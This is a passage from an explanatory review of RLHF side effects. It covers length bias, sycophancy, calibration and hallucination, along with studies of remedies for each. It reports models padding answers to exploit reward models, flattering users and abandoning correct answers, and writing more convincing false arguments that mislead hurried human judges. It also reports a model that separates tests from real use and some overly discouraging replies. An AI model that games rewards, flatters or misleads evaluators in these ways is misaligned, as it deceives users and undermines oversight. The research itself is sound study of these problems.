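Developers then throw the length score away and run reinforcement learning on the quality score alone.

On held-out comparisons from the Open Assistant dataset, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. To test the effect on policies, Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, an SFT model, with many settings and compared the best results at each length, using GPT-4 as the judge. At about 210 tokens and above (the SFT model averaged 220), policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when those also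 had a length penalty and more tuning. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers to those from models matched for length, though each comparison covered only 60 prompts.

ODIN's quality score still tends to favour longer answers, even though its correlation with length is near zero. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN agreed with them in 82% of those pairs, but in only 45% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. It therefore favoured the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. This is probably because training removes the correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, which can leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

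### When is a longer answer a better one?

Some of the added length improves the answers. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may reflect informativeness, and one of their examples supports this. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model picked paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a paragraph explaining why the other options fail. Removing the effect of length from a reward entirely would penalise some answers for being thorough.

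Model judges such as GPT-4 also tend to favour long answers. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses such a judge to compare each model's answers with a baseline's, so developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. The usual correction comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then calculates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

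The corrected win rate is a clear improvement, but developers can still influence it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length specified in its instructions. The regression also removes the average effect of both padding and useful detail, because it can't distinguish between them. The same paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, and proposes stating the desired length in the prompt.

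### Length growth under DPO

DPO can make answers much longer than those in its training data, even though it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports this for two datasets. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 38 and 35. Models with 2.8 billion parameters trained on these comparisons wrote answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of the data, and a smaller KL coefficient made them longer still. Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, with an increase from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

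The cause resembles the one in ordinary RLHF. Park and colleagues found that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in DPO's implicit reward on answers that the trained policies wrote, but little or none of it on answers in the dataset. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the reward being a sum over tokens, which tends to make it larger in magnitude for longer answers. Its modified loss made answers 10% to 40% shorter than standard DPO's.

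Park and colleagues' own remedy starts from a reward with a penalty of α per token. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward adds one term inside the σ of the loss:

α · (length of chosen − length of rejected)

When the chosen answer is the longer one, the new term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from pairs where the chosen answer is shorter.

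With this term and a small KL coefficient, the models wrote answers as short as those of standard DPO with a coefficient ten times larger, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. A high KL coefficient limits length, but it blocks useful changes as well as padding. On dialogue, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising, while the model trained with the term kept improving for two full passes.

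### Length bias in current reward models

Developers of reward models have known about length bias for years and now curate their data to remove it, with uneven results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on a public dataset that it describes as having no explicit preference for length. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length. The paper's method reduced this to 0.47, the lowest of the methods it compared.

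Some newer reward models are biased against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. An older model based on DeBERTa usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise, so it was evidently rewarding length. Several recent models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose than when it was concise.

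A reward model of this second kind can still lead a policy to write longer answers. Fein and colleagues describe Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is among the best on public leaderboards, as one of the overcorrected reward models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used it to train Qwen3-8B on chat prompts, and average length on the Arena-Hard benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The two findings are compatible because the direction of the bias depends on the kind of answer. On a broader benchmark than school maths, Fein and colleagues found that this reward model's scores still tended to rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A test on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of what a policy will do on another.

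Li and colleagues' explanation of why length penalties so often fail also fits the failures that Singhal and colleagues saw. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the policy can always gain by writing less, however bad the answer is. In their runs, subtracting a penalty lowered the underlying reward at every strength they tried. They multiply instead:

new reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length)

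The average covers a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and α is 0.33. A reward of 0.8 falls to 0.60 for an answer of average length and to 0.48 for one twice as long. A poor answer's reward of 0.1 falls to 0.075 at average length and to 0.086 at half that length, so shortening bad answers gains almost nothing.

With this change, Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard averaged 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their original length. They scored 92.8, compared with 90.6 for the model that wrote twice as much and 77.2 before training. At least on this benchmark, the extra thousand tokens did not improve the score. But shorter answers are not always better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the same reward model's scores, and the policy's answers became shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate.

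## Why do answers become more flattering?

Sycophancy means putting agreement with users, or praise for them, ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. A sycophantic model may praise a poor poem because the user wrote it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. By the covariance identity, RLHF makes such answers more common if they tend to receive higher rewards than the alternatives. That depends first on the people whose choices train the reward model.

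### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user doubted its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's wrong guess, even a hesitant one, cut LLaMA 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

To see whether human feedback encouraged flattering answers, the team took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from these labels. It works like the Bradley–Terry formula, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward gap. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

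Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it did not always rank first. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias towards agreement is slight. RLHF can magnify it, though, as it can with length. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 raises the share of answers with the feature from 30% to 83%.

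In each prompt of a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive falsehoods, because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. The 95% probably also reflects higher scores for detail, which the bare corrections lacked.

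Crowdworkers without internet access compared sycophantic answers with corrections that included explanations. They usually preferred the corrections, but did so less reliably when the misconceptions were harder.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they wanted to hear. It was already sycophantic before this stage, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining and SFT also contribute.

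### When agreement earns more reward

Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause prompt by prompt. From the earlier study, they took test questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

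On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the error had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better at favouring corrections.

The researchers next sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and ran best-of-N with a different SFT model. A larger N made the chosen answer sycophantic more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. These opposite effects can cancel out in an average over all prompts, which may partly explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

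The test is a little circular, since a reward model that prefers agreement will select it. But it does show that scores for answers written on instruction predict what happens with answers that another model writes without such instructions. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Instructions to support the user may produce a warmer or more assertive style, and the reward models may partly have favoured that style.

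In the same experiment, the SFT model agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF with PPO. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it is the comparison that the theory describes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

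OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

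OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score on user feedback by 2 points. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4. With weights of 60% and 40%, it raises the total by 0.2, although neither signal has changed.

Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias because users rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer agreement. OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers.

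The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so these tests partly measured the same signal that training had optimised. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

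By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

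This account fits the theory well, but it is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake. The company did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up signal's contribution is unknown.

### Newer models

Developers have reported lower sycophancy since then. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, lists prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model.

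Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, so the reduction in flattery may have gone too far in some answers. Sonnet 5 also generated more remarks than earlier models about possibly being in a test, and its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but a good score on a sycophancy test is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations if the model can distinguish them from tests.

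### How sycophantic are models after SFT?

Several 2026 studies compare successive checkpoints of the same open models. They mostly examine DPO or a similar method instead of RLHF with a separate reward model, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three model families for sycophancy in three ways. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, and the second how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated. The third scores open-ended advice for habits such as validating the user and accepting their premises. Each cell below gives the sycophancy score in percent for the base model, then after SFT, then after preference training.

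| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest changes in the advice test came during SFT. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most during a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from 81.8% to 93.5%.

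These results count against the view that sycophancy first appears in preference training, at least in small open models. Human preferences may still have contributed, because other models wrote much of the SFT data, and many of those models had themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this possible influence.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They gave 13 checkpoints multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option. A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the option the user suggests. The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. The model switches to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead, so a push of 2 overturns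 a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3.

When the suggestion came before the question, every base model already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Later training made the models' original answers lead the alternatives by a margin about 2 to 20 times larger. The later models therefore changed their answers less often, even though suggestions generally influenced them at least as strongly. A model that rarely changes its answers can be more certain of them but no less open to influence.

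The second behaviour is giving in to the user after answering. When the user merely objected, the base models mostly kept their answers, whereas the released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held with little confidence. The behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave in most and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the problem grew at every training stage. Yao and colleagues tested only single-letter answers from models that did not reason first.

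### The same answers, with and without a contrast

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of imitation with preference training. The researchers asked factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 wordings. OLMo 3 agreed with the challenge 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. When the researchers used SFT on only the preferred answers from the same DPO data, sycophancy rose by less than half as much.

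Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise for the same DPO stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their rebuttals grew more forceful and included citations. The SFT model already gave in to most of these rebuttals, which probably left less room for an increase.

In much of OLMo 3's DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones, so raters who liked flattery were not the cause. In the challenge test, though, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

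Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through DPO's implicit reward. If model C writes all the chosen answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

where p is the probability each model gives to an answer y. Training on this reward favours whatever distinguishes C from R, including habits that no single example displays. SFT on C's answers involves no comparison with R, which would explain the smaller effect.

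Swapping the labels supports this explanation. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when the large model's answers were labeled as chosen, and 0.6% of the time when the tiny model's were. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples left sycophancy about as high as before.

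Training on Tülu 3's official DPO data, for which an AI judge had selected answers from a varied pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can therefore raise or lower sycophancy in the same SFT model, depending on which models wrote the answers. The researchers recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

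### Training against sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction to the reward itself. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward is

r − λA, with λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This is the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. It also leaves the ideal policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce.

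Suppose β = 1 and 40% of the reference model's answers agree with the user's mistake. Half of those score 2 and half score 0, while every correction scores 0.5. Without a penalty, the share of agreeing answers rises to 63%. With a penalty of 0.5, the difference between the average scores, the share still rises to 51%, because the exponential gives extra weight to the answers that score 2. The formula gives a penalty of 0.93, which keeps the share at 40%.

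Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not test it in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Even if the penalty works as derived, it only keeps sycophancy at the reference model's level, which the SFT results above suggest could be high.

The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a false belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief through selective framing. If the detector misses such answers, they keep the reward for agreeing and avoid the penalty, so training will favour them and the policy will learn to exploit the detector as another proxy.

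Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid both a detector and labelled answers. Their model answers the same true-or-false question many times while a user presses a view. Each time, it also predicts how the whole group of answers will split. The main part of the reward is

log (actual share of this answer / predicted share of this answer)

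Suppose 60% of the answers side with the user, but the share predicted in the answers was 75%. An answer that sides with the user then gets a reward of log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and one that disagrees gets log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. A second term rewards accurate predictions, and without it the reduction in sycophancy disappeared.

On their benchmark, the method cut the rate at which the model switched answers under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. It recovers the answer the model would give without pressure, so it can't correct that answer if it's wrong. SFT on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer did about as well. It needs labelled answers but takes considerably less computation.

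## Does RLHF make answers less factual?

Models also state falsehoods that no user has suggested. For example, a model may invent a court case or confidently give a wrong birthday. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), RLHF's effect on them remains debated.

The covariance identity implies that RLHF can make false answers more or less common, depending on how their rewards compare with those of true answers. Raters mark down the errors they notice but may reward the ones they miss. The answer also depends on what a study measures, because after RLHF a model may make fewer false statements but be more overconfident about them, or the remaining ones may be harder for people to detect.

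### How often are answers false?

The InstructGPT results are mixed. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where an answer should add no information, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and the RLHF models 21%. Ouyang and colleagues give the SFT model's rate only in a chart, where it is lower than the RLHF models' rates. So SFT and RLHF together reduced hallucination, but the RLHF stage seems to have reversed part of SFT's improvement. The comparison would be unfair if the SFT model wrote shorter answers, which have less room for invention. In a separate toxicity test, the team suspected the SFT model of giving very short or degenerate answers.

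Results on the TruthfulQA benchmark are different. Its 817 questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack. Scoring models classify each answer by whether it is true and whether it is informative, because a model can avoid all falsehoods by declining to answer. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The cautious prompt adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The last row is the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT, which was trained with a mix of PPO and further training on ordinary text.

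| Model | Plain prompt: true | Plain prompt: true and informative | Cautious prompt: true | Cautious prompt: true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| PPO with ordinary text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the plain prompt, RLHF was clearly better. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. With the cautious prompt, the SFT model gave true answers more often than InstructGPT, though few of them were informative. The ranking therefore depends on the prompt and on whether evasive answers count as successes.

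Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured citation errors at successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 (in two sizes) and OLMo 2. The models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. An answer counted as a failure if any of its citations didn't exist or didn't support the claim. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated failure rate rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the rise occurred during SFT, and the rate changed little after that.

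The base models rarely cited anything, so this comparison can make SFT look worse than it is. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 55% after SFT and 76% after DPO. SFT can also cause hallucinations by training a model to state facts it hasn't learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports fewer hallucinations when the training examples are limited to facts the base model has learned.

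When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the failure rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 34% to 74%. A rater who counts citations without checking them would prefer such answers, so reward hacking could explain the increase. But a model that was only following the instruction would produce the same pattern. Before collecting the data, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works, where the incentive to invent a citation is strongest, but it didn't. The study did not vary the reward during training, so it can't establish the cause.

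### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The best-known evidence on how reinforcement learning affects calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints. The charts compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely after pretraining but much less closely after reinforcement learning.

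Pretraining favours calibration because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. If a model overestimated the probability of all its confident answers by the same factor, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove this kind of error. RLHF has a different objective, which can damage calibration even when the reward is perfectly accurate.

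Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest, and the model gives A a probability of 60%. Developers then train it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, at β = 0.1. The average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the ideal policy gives A a probability of

0.6 · exp(6) / [0.6 · exp(6) + 0.4 · exp(4)] = 92%

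Accuracy rises from 52% to 58%, because the model now chooses the likelier answer more often. But its calibration gets worse, because it gives 92% probability to an answer that is right only 60% of the time. Worse calibration therefore doesn't mean that a model states more falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues prove the stronger result that good calibration, in a sense close to this one, forces base models to make errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the text it trained on.

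Some of the lost calibration is easy to recover. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with three corrected versions of each and reports better calibration with all three corrections. One of them, temperature scaling, only makes all the model's probabilities less extreme by a common factor, so at least part of the problem was general overconfidence.

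There is little public evidence about the newest commercial models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, looked through the reports that accompany major releases and found none since GPT-4's that explicitly evaluated calibration.

Most users never see these probabilities, so they judge a model's confidence from its wording. The reward model may directly favour an assured tone. Fein and colleagues found that overconfidence was also a problem in the reward models they tested for length bias.

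### Do people believe the false answers?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter SFT models further with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after the PPO training. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer.

In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage but only three minutes for each question, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read the whole passage.

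In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose two tests because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and the judges' ratings was 0.59, almost as high as between two judges (0.63).

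In all three settings, people approved more answers after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more often correct.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

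The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than a coin toss. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF than before.

When the SFT model argued for a wrong answer, it was often incoherent, sometimes starting with one choice and ending with the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more believable. Its programs had fewer helper functions and were harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem failed the judge's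 first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

The problem came from rewarding answers that convince hurried evaluators, not from reinforcement learning alone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The experiment used small models and tasks that were hard to check in the time allowed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Its findings are still compatible with the TruthfulQA results. Many raters can recognise a popular myth or look it up, so RLHF can train a model not to repeat it, but few can check an argument about a long passage in three minutes. A plausible reading is that RLHF removes errors that raters catch and makes the remaining errors look more convincing.

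### When does guessing pay?

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A developer who picks the model with the best scores will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

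Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and should say that it doesn't know. Stating the threshold matters because the best behaviour depends on it, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that the question doesn't mention.

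The logic is sound, but it applies less directly to RLHF than to training with verifiable rewards, which often score answers simply as right or wrong. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without reasoning training. They attribute this to reinforcement learning on maths and code without also training for factual accuracy. A habit of guessing could also contribute, but the comparison doesn't test for it.

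A learned reward model can score expressions of uncertainty highly if the raters do. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to reward humility, and suspects that this made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories. Their argument is stronger as an explanation of why hallucinations persist through later training than as evidence that RLHF adds new ones.

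### Rewarding correct facts

If raters don't check facts, developers can base the reward on fact-checking instead. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Their model wrote several biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked the claims against Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer for DPO.

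They also tried a version that needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and samples 20 answers from a base model. The share of answers that match the most common one is used to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. The estimate depends on calibration, which base models have and RLHF tends to weaken.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer for models based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

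| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: correct | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Ordinary RLHF mostly changed how much the model said. Its biographies contained more correct and incorrect claims than the SFT model's, and its medical answers contained fewer of both. The share of claims that were correct was only slightly higher in biographies and the same in medical answers. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat separately, so this isn't a clean comparison with the SFT model. Training on the Wikipedia checks cut errors by half or more and still left more correct claims than SFT. The confidence method also reduced errors, but it lost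 a few correct claims.

The automatic checker is also a proxy, so Tian and colleagues had people check answers from an earlier Llama model. For biographies, human ratings of accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as the checker reported. For medical answers they rose from 66% to 84%, so the checker overstated the gain, reporting 27 points instead of 18. The training also affected style. GPT-4 rated most of the new answers less conversational, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

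The effect of preference training on factual accuracy depends on where the preference data comes from. *FLAME* (2024) describes using DPO to train a model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own unaided ones. Although the preferred biographies were more accurate, the model hallucinated more after DPO than its SFT counterpart. DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by a fact checker, did reduce errors. The gains may also not extend far beyond the training topic. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly all the preference methods tested improved Llama 3's biographies but did poorly on other kinds of factual questions.

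Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct ordinary preference data instead of replacing it. They label each answer as factual or not, and reverse the preference in any pair where the preferred answer is the less factual one. They also give more weight to pairs with a clear difference in factuality. The hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 42% to 8%, and the method beat standard DPO on all seven models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

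Reinforcement learning against a fact checker is harder because the policy can learn to exploit the checker. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the share of claims that were correct, the model wrote much shorter answers, since it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty. When the reward also took the amount of detail into account, adding irrelevant facts raised it. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

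Their final reward combines three parts. If T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that the checker supports, then

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The weight λ sets how many errors a longer answer can contain and still score higher than a shorter one. On the first part alone, an answer with 9 claims, all correct, scores 0.90, and an answer with 50 claims, 40 of them correct, scores 0.78. With a made-up λ of 0.1, the totals are 1.13 and 1.16, so the longer answer scores higher despite its ten false claims. The third part discourages answers that are accurate but off the point. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise adds a general preference score to its factuality reward, along with a penalty for length.

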